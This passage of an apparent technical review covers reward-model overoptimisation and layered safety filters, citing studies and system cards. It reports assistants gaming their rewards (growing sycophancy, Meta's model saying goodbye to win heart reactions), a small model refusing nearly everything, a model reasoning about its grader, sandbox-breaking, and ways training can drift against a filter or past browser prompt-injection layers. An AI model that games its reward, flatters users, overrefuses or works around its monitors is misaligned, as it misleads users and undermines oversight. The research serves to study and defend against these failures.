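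The test with real language models used 714 harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, each with 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, admitting those with a safety score of at least 0.95. Wachi and colleagues ranked the same admitted answers with two preference models. Their standard for which answers were unsafe was the classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They repeated the test of the first preference model with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter. The table leaves out cases in which every answer failed the filter.

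| Filter and ranker | Unsafe answers returned, *N* = 1 | Unsafe answers returned, *N* = 256 | Of these, no safe answer had passed | Of these, an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns add up to the total, apart from rounding. With a single draw there is nothing to rank, so every unsafe answer returned is the filter's error. With 256 draws, at least one safe answer has nearly always passed the filter along with any unsafe ones, and most failures come from the ranking. Replacing Beaver with Skywork did not change which answers passed the filter, but it halved the final rate of unsafe answers.

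Beaver is the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project, whose workers judged helpfulness separately from harm. It may therefore give high scores to detailed answers to harmful requests, whereas Skywork does well on RewardBench 2's safety questions. These results suggest keeping some weight on safety in the second stage's ranking, even though the first stage is meant to deal with it.

The rates apply to prompts designed to cause harm, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer unsafe answers. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, and some of the recorded failures may be disagreements between two classifiers. The theory covers only independent draws. Wachi and colleagues expect that repeatedly revising an answer to raise its score could amplify errors more, but they did not test this.

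### How a small bias towards agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out what optimisation does when a preference model favours answers that repeat the user's mistake. As in steering, the best compromise between score and KL divergence weights each answer by e^(*r*/β). Let *p* be the share of the assistant's answers that agree with the mistake, *m*₁ the average of e^(*r*/β) over those answers, and *m*₀ the average over the answers that correct it. After optimisation, the share that agrees is

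*p* · *m*₁ / (*p* · *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *m*₀)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The table shows the result when every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one.

| β | Agreement after optimisation, from 20% | Agreement after optimisation, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 60% |

The bias in the score is the same in every row, but a smaller β, which means stronger optimisation, turns it into a much larger change in behaviour. An assistant that almost never agrees with the mistake is better protected at first, because optimisation has few such answers to make more common.

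Comparing average scores can miss the problem. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4. The agreeing answers average only 0.4. At β = 4, optimisation reduces agreement, but at β = 1, the rare high scores dominate and agreement increases. Best-of-*N* works similarly, since a larger *N* gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

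The public preference models mentioned earlier favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers ran best-of-*N* separately on these prompts and on the rest, agreement increased with *N* on the first group and decreased on the second. An average over all prompts could hide both changes.

The paper traces the bias to the comparisons. If labellers tend to choose answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them, the preference model learns the same preference. The researchers suspect the tendency is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022, because a labeller who holds a misconception will prefer to see it confirmed. The paper's experiments don't test this conjecture, but a developer could reduce the risk by having someone else label the answers.

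The smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising is a penalty on agreeing answers of

λ = β · log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if *m*₁ is not larger. In the table's example λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap. The penalty requires a detector for agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief, and training could exploit mistakes in either. The researchers derived the correction but did not test it.

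A related experiment replaced the preference model with simulated users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen assistant to comfort users played by another language model, and used those users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50 per cent. They tested the trained assistants on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

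For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users, the share of at-fault posters whom the assistant told they were not in the wrong rose by three to four points. The assistant could still distinguish at-fault posters from blameless ones about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely helped at-fault posters. The share told that they weren't rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who didn't.

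The assistant could not identify which users wanted validation, so it gave more to everyone. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the assistant mostly learned to endorse the users who wanted endorsement, whether or not they were at fault. Common benchmarks for flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Most of the experiments used one small assistant, and users who seek comfort may not be typical of chatbot users.

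### Training on the approval of real users

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the assistant flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

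A signal can lose its influence in this way even if it doesn't change. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 0.4 ahead of a flattering one, and user approval puts the flattering one 1.0 ahead. If approval has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.1, but if the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the shift. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation for release measured flattery.

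Meta has published measurements of a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, the "love" reaction. Users did this for about one reply in 1,000. They used the prediction as a reward alongside a helpfulness model (weight 0.7) and a safety model (weight 0.3). Each of the three models scored answers to its own set of prompts. The researchers then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

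| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

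Before this training, the love model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of love reactions across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained on love. So the model could be reliable for comparing assistants and still be exploitable as a reward, because training produced answers in which a farewell was no longer a sign of a satisfied user.

The love model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly. Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to counteract the bias, but safety scores still fell in both versions. They had not yet tried their suggested fix, which is to reward love only when the helpfulness score is high. This should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

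### Drifting towards the filter's boundary

A safety filter that stays in place after training can also shape what the assistant learns. Suppose the filter estimates the probability *t* that an answer is unsafe and blocks the answer if *t* is 0.5 or more. If training rewards answers only for passing the filter, an answer with *t* at 0.49 gets the same reward as one at 0.01. Where a little more risk makes an answer more useful, the assistant has an incentive to give answers close to the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Even if its probabilities are accurate, the filter wrongly passes 49 per cent of answers at 0.49 and wrongly blocks 49 per cent of those at 0.51.

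Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a reward called Boundary Guidance that pushes answers away from this region:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) + |*t*(*x*, *y*) − 0.5|

Here *u* is a preference model's score for usefulness. The second term gives 0.01 to an answer at 0.49 and 0.45 to an answer at 0.05. It also gives 0.45 to a plainly unsafe answer at 0.95. The reasoning is that the filter will catch such an answer, so it puts the user at less risk than a borderline one. An assistant trained this way therefore depends on the filter staying on.

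Ball and Haupt trained four assistants, using Llama Guard 2 to filter answers and Skywork-Reward-V2 to score their usefulness. GPT-4.1 rated what a user would receive. Blocked answers counted as harmless and unhelpful.

| Assistant | Average harm before | Average harm after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
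| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The answers did move away from the boundary. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the 7-billion-parameter assistant's answers with *t* below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87 to 97 per cent. The largest model's loss of helpfulness was not statistically significant.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the boundary term, because training on Skywork's score alone also produces a safe and useful assistant. Ball and Haupt found no consistent advantage for the combined reward over training on *u* alone. Training on the boundary term alone worked at least as well as training on *u*, except in the smallest assistant, which learned to refuse almost everything. That assistant's helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

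The method also needs a capable filter. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter assistant on the boundary term alone with ShieldGemma, a smaller classifier, harm fell but helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. In another variant, they rewarded clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts and clearly safe answers to the rest. The assistants then refused fewer dangerous requests, and the filter did not catch all of the unsafe answers. Average harm in the largest model rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Boundary Guidance does not protect against answers that the filter confidently misjudges, and could make them more common.

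### KL penalties and bounded rewards

The oldest remedy is the KL penalty, which penalises drift from the reference model. In an experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the preference score but increased the assistant's win rate against its starting version.

The penalty measures how far an assistant has moved, but not in which direction. Zhang and colleagues compared assistants at the same KL divergence and found that those trained with more validation-seeking users still endorsed more at-fault posters. A large enough error can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose the assistant writes a bad answer once in a million times, and the preference model scores it 20 points above everything else. Making it almost the only answer adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence. With a penalty weight of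 1, the 20-point gain exceeds the 13.8-point penalty, so optimisation favours the bad answer.

Bounding the reward leaves little to gain from extreme scores. Fu and colleagues have the reference model answer the same prompt, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the new answer's lead in score over the reference answer into a reward between 0 and 1. A lead of 5 gives a reward of 0.993, and raising the lead to 20 adds less than 0.01.

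Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. After one pass through the data, the assistant trained on the raw score won 0.1 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting version on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the one trained on the bounded reward won 70.8 per cent. The gap is so wide partly because the raw-score run had already collapsed, and stopping it earlier would have produced a better assistant.

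Limiting the scores isn't enough by itself. An assistant trained on scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their mean won no comparisons. Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The benefit of this shape was smaller with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which has no critic. They take this as evidence that much of the gain comes from making the critic's predictions more stable.

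The formula keeps the order of any two answers to a prompt when both are compared with the same reference, so if the preference model ranks a dangerous answer above a safe one, the dangerous one still gets the higher reward. For the same reason, bounding the score does not change which answer best-of-*N* selects.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score the same answer. If one model overrates an answer and the others don't, the average or lowest score will reveal a problem that a single score would miss. Running several large networks takes a lot of compute, which a method called WARM avoids by averaging their parameters into one model. In Fu and colleagues' test, WARM gave a win rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the raw score and 70.8 per cent for the bounded reward.

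Earlier studies cited by Fu and colleagues found that ensembles of preference models reduce overoptimisation but don't remove errors the models share. Suppose each of three models overrates one bad answer in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three overrate the same answer only one time in 1,000, but if they learned the same error from the same labels, all three overrate the same one in ten. Models built from the same base model can also share its biases.

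### Coverage control

Wachi and colleagues' remedy for filter-then-rank selection limits how far the ranking can concentrate on a few answers. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps the filter but replaces the rule that the highest score always wins. It first limits the scores to a fixed range and then picks one admitted answer at random, with each answer weighted by

max(0, (*r* − λ)/β)

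The method sets λ so that the weights average 1. A larger β moves the choice closer to a plain random draw. Suppose four admitted answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β at 1, λ is 1.67, and the answers' chances of selection are 0, 8, 33 and 58 per cent. With β at 4, the chances are 16, 22, 28 and 34 per cent.

If κ is the unsafe share of the answers that the filter admits and *S* is the width of the score range, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

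κ + √((*S*/β) · κ · (1 − κ))

This limit does not depend on the number of draws. In the simulation described earlier, κ was 2.5 per cent, *S* was 4 and β was 1, which gives a limit of 34 per cent. The measured rate was much lower, between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every *N* up to 8,192. Ordinary ranking reached 99.96 per cent at *N* = 8,192. At β = 0.02, the rate with 8,192 draws was 15 per cent, because the method had become almost as aggressive as ordinary ranking.

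This caution makes the results less safe when the ranker is good. With Skywork and 256 draws, the method returned unsafe answers in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary ranking, because it made less use of Skywork's preference for safe answers. It also cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through.

### Penalties updated during training

The remedies so far do not require anyone to know which errors the assistant is exploiting. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for them while training is under way:

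1. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 of the assistant's recent answers and their scores.
2. If it finds an undesirable habit that the preference model seems to reward, it writes a description of it, and this becomes a penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list, and each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the reward.
4. When none of the sampled answers shows a habit any longer, its penalty leaves the list.

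The preference model still supplies the main reward. The benchmark scores on the two tasks described at the start of this section were as follows.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With updated penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | Preference model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing | With updated penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

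The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it. At the end of training, the counselling replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. Both tasks measured quality, not whether the method stops an assistant from learning to give dangerous answers.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several answers. This works for a verbal tic, but a rare dangerous answer may not appear in a sample of 32. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 3 per cent of samples will include one. Checking every answer also adds to the cost of training.

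Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model. They took about 15,000 pairs in which only one answer showed a known bad habit, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, rising from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained the counselling assistant against the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the assistant exploited mostly different habits from before.

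## The preference model among other safeguards

The remedies for overoptimisation reduce the preference model's errors but don't eliminate them, so developers add other safeguards. These act at different times and have access to different information.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes, "My bathroom cleaner isn't strong enough. What can I add to it from under the sink?" The request is innocent, but a careless answer could lead the user to make a poisonous gas.

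Training is the only safeguard that makes the assistant less likely to write bad answers. If safety had enough weight in the reward, most of the answers it might write will warn against mixing products. But if one answer in 500 still recommends a dangerous mixture, training alone can't stop that answer from reaching the user.

An input check classifies the message before the assistant writes anything. It can reject a plain request for a weapon with little computation, or sort messages by topic so that later checks can be stricter for high-stakes topics. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of such a system for biology, in which a fast classifier first determines only whether the content is related to biology. The question about bathroom cleaner passes because the input check runs before there is an answer to examine.

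The assistant now generates four answers. A method that steers the text during generation could turn it away from a dangerous sentence before the sentence is complete. Without steering, the four answers might be a clear warning, vague advice, a flat refusal and a recipe for a "stronger" mixture.

The preference model ranks these four answers and returns the warning. Only this stage picks the good answer over the merely harmless ones. If all four are recipes, it still returns one of them unless it has a score threshold.

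An output check then examines the chosen answer together with the question. It can catch an answer that the preference model overrated, such as a well-written warning that wrongly lists one combination as safe. It can also enforce a rule that the developer adopted after training the assistant and the preference model. If the answer fails, the user gets the fallback.

Logging and review happen after the user has read the answer, too late to protect that user, but they let reviewers look at many conversations together. One question about cleaning products is unremarkable, but forty in a day from the same account, each about a different gas, may call for action. Review can also reveal habits in the assistant that no single answer would show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the model's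 training. The clearest problem was that the model tended to state final answers more confidently than its reasoning justified.

Staff can't review every conversation, so they need a way to find the ones that matter. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how Claude assesses each conversation after replying, without showing the user the result. The assessments don't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, they flag 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These percentages are measured against the expensive classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that it misses.

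### How safety classifiers differ from preference models

Input and output checks are usually safety classifiers. The table compares a preference model with two kinds of classifier: Meta's Llama Guard, which uses a list of harm categories, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from a written constitution.

| | Preference model | Llama Guard | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
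| Training data | Pairs of answers, with the better one marked | Texts labelled under a list of categories | Artificial conversations generated from the constitution |
| Output | A score for ranking answers | Safe or unsafe | A score for harm, updated as the answer is written |
| Changing the policy | New comparisons and more training | A new category list in the prompt, and more training if the model doesn't follow it | A new constitution, new data and more training |
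| Work per reply | One pass for each candidate answer | One pass for each text checked | Since 2026, almost none for about 95 per cent of exchanges |

A list of categories doesn't make clear which requests are acceptable. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a category such as violence or self-harm contains both harmful and legitimate requests. Its classifier learns from a constitution that describes both sides of each boundary, including legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism, victim support and defenders' analysis of attacks. The developers finalize the constitution before they generate any training data. For household chemicals, the constitution could allow a list of products never to mix and forbid instructions for making toxic gas from them. A preference model has to infer the same boundary from people's choices.

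External classifiers also let a developer change the rules without retraining the assistant. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, argue that this matters because acceptable content differs between regions and organisations, and retraining an assistant for every new concern is expensive. Anthropic uses this approach in two products that share one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has more permissive ones and is open only to vetted users.

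The classifier can be small. Islam and Surdeanu's has 304 million parameters and marks the words in a prompt that led to its decision. Trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, it scored 87.7 out of 100 on that dataset's test and 81.6 on AEGIS2.0, which it was not trained on. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.8 and 77.3. GuardReasoner, which also has 8 billion parameters and reasons before it decides, scored slightly higher than the small model, at 89.0 and 83.1, but needed up to 78 gigabytes of graphics memory.

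### Misses and false alarms

A single score does not show how a guard's errors are split between harmful and harmless prompts. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless prompts.

| Guard | Errors on harmful prompts | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.9% | 42.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.8% | 35.7% |
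| WildGuard | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| GuardAdvisor | 14.1% | 4.9% |

The guards with the fewest misses raise the most false alarms. GuardAdvisor, which Huang and colleagues built themselves, was scored more strictly than the others because a correct label with a wrong explanation also counted as an error. About 30 per cent of the harmless prompts came from WildGuard's own test collection, which may have helped WildGuard. The researchers used each guard's label without adjusting the threshold. A developer who can adjust it may get far fewer false alarms from the same guard, but more misses.

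Comparable figures for preference models are rare because most tests only measure whether the model picks the best of several answers. One exception is Meta's test of the Llama 2 safety threshold, described earlier. The test set contained a much higher proportion of unsafe answers than ordinary traffic does, so in a product a smaller share of the answers below the threshold would be unsafe.

Suppose an assistant writes a million answers, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are harmful and 999,000 are good. A filter that detects 95 per cent of the harmful answers stops 950 and lets 50 through. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the good answers, it stops 9,990 of those. Fewer than one in eleven of the blocked answers is then harmful, even though both error rates sound low. To stop no more good answers than harmful ones, the filter would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

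### Constitutional Classifiers and their 2026 version

Anthropic's classifiers show how a developer can reach such low rates with an acceptable amount of extra compute. The original system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. It added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the assistant and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with a single one that evaluates the answer in the context of the request. This needed 50 per cent more compute than the separate ones, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front to select which exchanges needed the full check.

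The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the full one and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. If checking everything with the full classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. The next saving therefore had to come from reducing the first stage's compute to almost nothing.

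The researchers did this with a linear probe. Like a preference model's scoring head, a probe multiplies an internal state by a set of weights, but the state is one that the assistant has to compute anyway. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and for those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

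final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the second stage and 500 end in a refusal.

The probe has to score an answer while the assistant is still writing it. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes dangerous, an ordinary loss would train the probe to put the risk at 50 per cent throughout the opening. This would be correct for a value function, which predicts how an answer will end, but a filter shouldn't block text that is still harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give a token more weight in the loss the more harmful the probe already scores the text at that point, so the label "harmful" has little effect on the opening. During training they also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

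Anthropic measured misses by paying people to attack each system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack is listed in the table as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected assistant would give.

| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Serious attacks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
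|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The evidence on security is weaker, because only one serious attack turned up in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 at the 2025 design's rate and 1.7 at the rate of the two classifiers in sequence. Differences this small could be due to chance. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, which could also explain some of the difference.

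The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but that older figure amounts to about 19 conversations. When they measured the 2025 design themselves, they found a rate of 0.073 per cent. Two of the newer systems also refused slightly less than the final one.

These percentages count every refusal, justified or not, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. They also limit how many harmful exchanges the system can be stopping. A system that refuses 500 exchanges in a million would miss at least half of the harmful ones if 1,000 in a million were harmful by its constitution. The system is useful because it covers only a few kinds of weapon, and requests for help with those are presumably much rarer than that.

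### A guard that advises

Huang and colleagues try to reduce the harm false alarms do, rather than their number. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, reads the user's prompt and writes a label and a short explanation. If the prompt is plainly harmless, it goes to the assistant unchanged. Otherwise the system puts the explanation in front of the prompt, and the assistant answers under its own guidelines. For the bathroom question, the explanation might be that the user is about to combine household chemicals without knowing the danger.

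In the earlier calculation, a guard that blocks would deny answers to 9,990 harmless requests. With a guard that advises, most of those users would still get an answer, though perhaps a more cautious one than they needed. But the assistant would also receive the 950 harmful requests that the guard detects, and whether it handles them safely depends on its training. GuardAdvisor is therefore better suited to doubtful requests than to requests for weapons. It also can't replace an output check, because it checks only prompts.

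The guard can also flag harmless prompts that an assistant might handle badly, such as questions full of typing errors or questions that a language model can't truthfully answer. Huang and colleagues had a language model compare GPT-4o-mini's replies with and without GuardAdvisor's advice. The advised reply won in 69 per cent of the cases that tested honesty and 63 per cent of those with errors in the text. To support the claim that advice reduces over-refusal, they give two examples, a request for romantic fiction and a question about reproductive health. Both turn out well, but they can't establish how often this happens.

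Training such a guard raised problems familiar from preference models. When the researchers increased the fine-tuning examples from 10,000 to 150,000, accuracy on harmful prompts rose from 91.5 to 96.7 per cent, but accuracy on harmless ones fell from 84.1 to 75.7 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning to make the guard less cautious. A reward for using the right keywords was exploitable because the guard could score well even when it labelled a prompt harmful but described it as harmless in its explanation. The final reward came from a language model that checked whether the label and explanation were correct and consistent.

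GuardAdvisor took 22 milliseconds per prompt, while a small Llama assistant took about 840 to answer. Huang and colleagues estimate a total delay of 2 to 10 per cent, depending on how many prompts are harmful. Their estimate includes the time for a second answer to every harmful prompt, but not to harmless prompts that the guard flags by mistake. If the guard flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the extra answers would add about 5 percentage points to the delay.

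### Two filters and the errors they share

A second filter helps only to the extent that it catches harmful answers the first one misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent get past both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 5 per cent still get through.

False alarms need the same treatment. The table applies the earlier figures, including the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, to a million answers.

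| Arrangement | Harmful answers let through, of 1,000 | Good answers stopped, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 9,990 |
| Two independent filters, either can block | 2.5 | 19,880 |
| Two independent filters, both must agree to block | 97.5 | 100 |
| Two filters with identical errors | 50 | 9,990 |

If either of two filters can block and their errors are independent, misses fall greatly but false alarms nearly double. Requiring both filters to agree does the opposite. Running the second filter only on what the first has flagged also means that both must agree to block, so the first has to be sensitive enough to miss very little. This is why Anthropic's probe flags 5.5 per cent of traffic when only 0.05 per cent ends in a refusal.

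Real filters fall somewhere between independence and identical errors. If each misses a share *m* of harmful answers and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ · *m* · (1 − *m*)

When *m* is 5 per cent, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the share nearly sevenfold, from 0.25 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

One way to reduce the correlation is to have the filters examine different things. Anthropic does this when Claude Opus 5 works in a web browser, where a page may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant. Probes check what comes in from the page, and a classifier checks the actions the assistant is about to take. In Anthropic's tests, which made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time without these layers and never with both. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two layers reduced the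 rate from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently, but it did not test each layer alone in the browser, so these results can't confirm that.

### Reusing the training model or holding one back

A preference model that supplied the training reward has already acted as a kind of first filter. If the developer runs it again on the finished assistant's answers, it will miss the same kinds of problems it missed during training.

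Suppose that before safety training the assistant writes 20,000 harmful answers per million, and the preference model detects 95 per cent of them, or 19,000. Training then removes 98 per cent of the answers the model detects and none of the 1,000 it misses. This leaves 380 detectable answers and the 1,000 missed ones, or 1,380 in total. If the same model is then used as an output filter, it stops the 380 and lets the 1,000 through. Its detection rate has fallen from 95 to 28 per cent, although the model has not changed. A held-out model, meaning one not used in the training, that also misses 5 per cent but makes independent errors would stop 1,311 of the 1,380 and let 69 through.

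The example may even make reuse look better than it is. In the example, training leaves the overlooked answers as common as before, but optimisation can make answers more common when the preference model scores them too highly.

There is still a case for reusing the preference model as a guard. The 380 answers are real failures, and the model can catch them by computing one more score. It may also recognise bad answers to unusual requests that were absent from its training. Developers would have only one set of labels to collect and keep up to date. They would also avoid conflicting standards, since a separate guard with stricter rules may block answers that the assistant was trained to give. Huang and colleagues describe this conflict between a creative assistant and a guard tuned to refuse. A small developer with no other filter is better off reusing its preference model than checking nothing.

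The closest experimental evidence supports using a different model for the output check from the one that supplied the training reward. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from attacks on Claude. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also prevented more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. The experiment did not include a filter that had also supplied a training reward, so it supports combining detectors that make different errors but does not measure how much protection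 is lost by reusing a reward model as a filter.

As with ensembles, a second model built on the same base model and the same labels is not really independent. The probe result suggests that giving the guard different information can help even when the labels stay the same. The developer also has to keep the guard out of training. If a team repeatedly adjusts the assistant until the guard blocks fewer answers, it is indirectly optimising against the guard. Boundary Guidance does this on purpose, which is one reason to add another check behind the filter.

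Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a further reason for caution. It reports that the model tends to reason about how its answers will be graded, though Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour. But an assistant that has learned its grader's criteria is better prepared to satisfy a guard that uses the same criteria than one that uses different criteria.

A sensible approach is to reuse the preference model from training to rank answers, where its ability to identify helpful ones is most useful, and to use a held-out model to decide which answers to block.

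### What developers disclose

Anthropic's system cards describe the filters around its assistants in much more detail than the training signal. The training passages in the Opus 5 card state that post-training aimed to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, a public statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have. They also mention paid workers who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection sounds like the comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022, but the passages don't disclose whether these choices train a separate preference model, how many there are or how much weight safety has in the reward. The Opus 4.8 card has almost identical wording.

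According to a text on MarketNews that appears to be a repost of Anthropic's own research, most of Claude 4's alignment training was standard reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat conversations, with no examples of an assistant using tools. The text attributes failures that appeared once the assistant had tools to this gap. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it continues to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, so its rewards should not act directly on the reasoning. By contrast, the safety model DeepSeek used for R1 scored the reasoning too.

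DeepSeek's 2025 paper describes the reward in much more detail, including the number of examples used to train each preference model, the text each one scored and the training steps that used them. OpenAI published the formula for its safe-completion reward the same year, and disclosed in its account of the GPT-4o update that users' ratings had been part of the reward.

More information is available about deployed filters, but it is hard to turn into error rates. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic admits that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless and borderline uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works on false positives, but the summary of these safeguards gives no rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports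 that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Without knowing how many of the requests blocked by Fable 5.1 were harmful, an outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from fewer false alarms.

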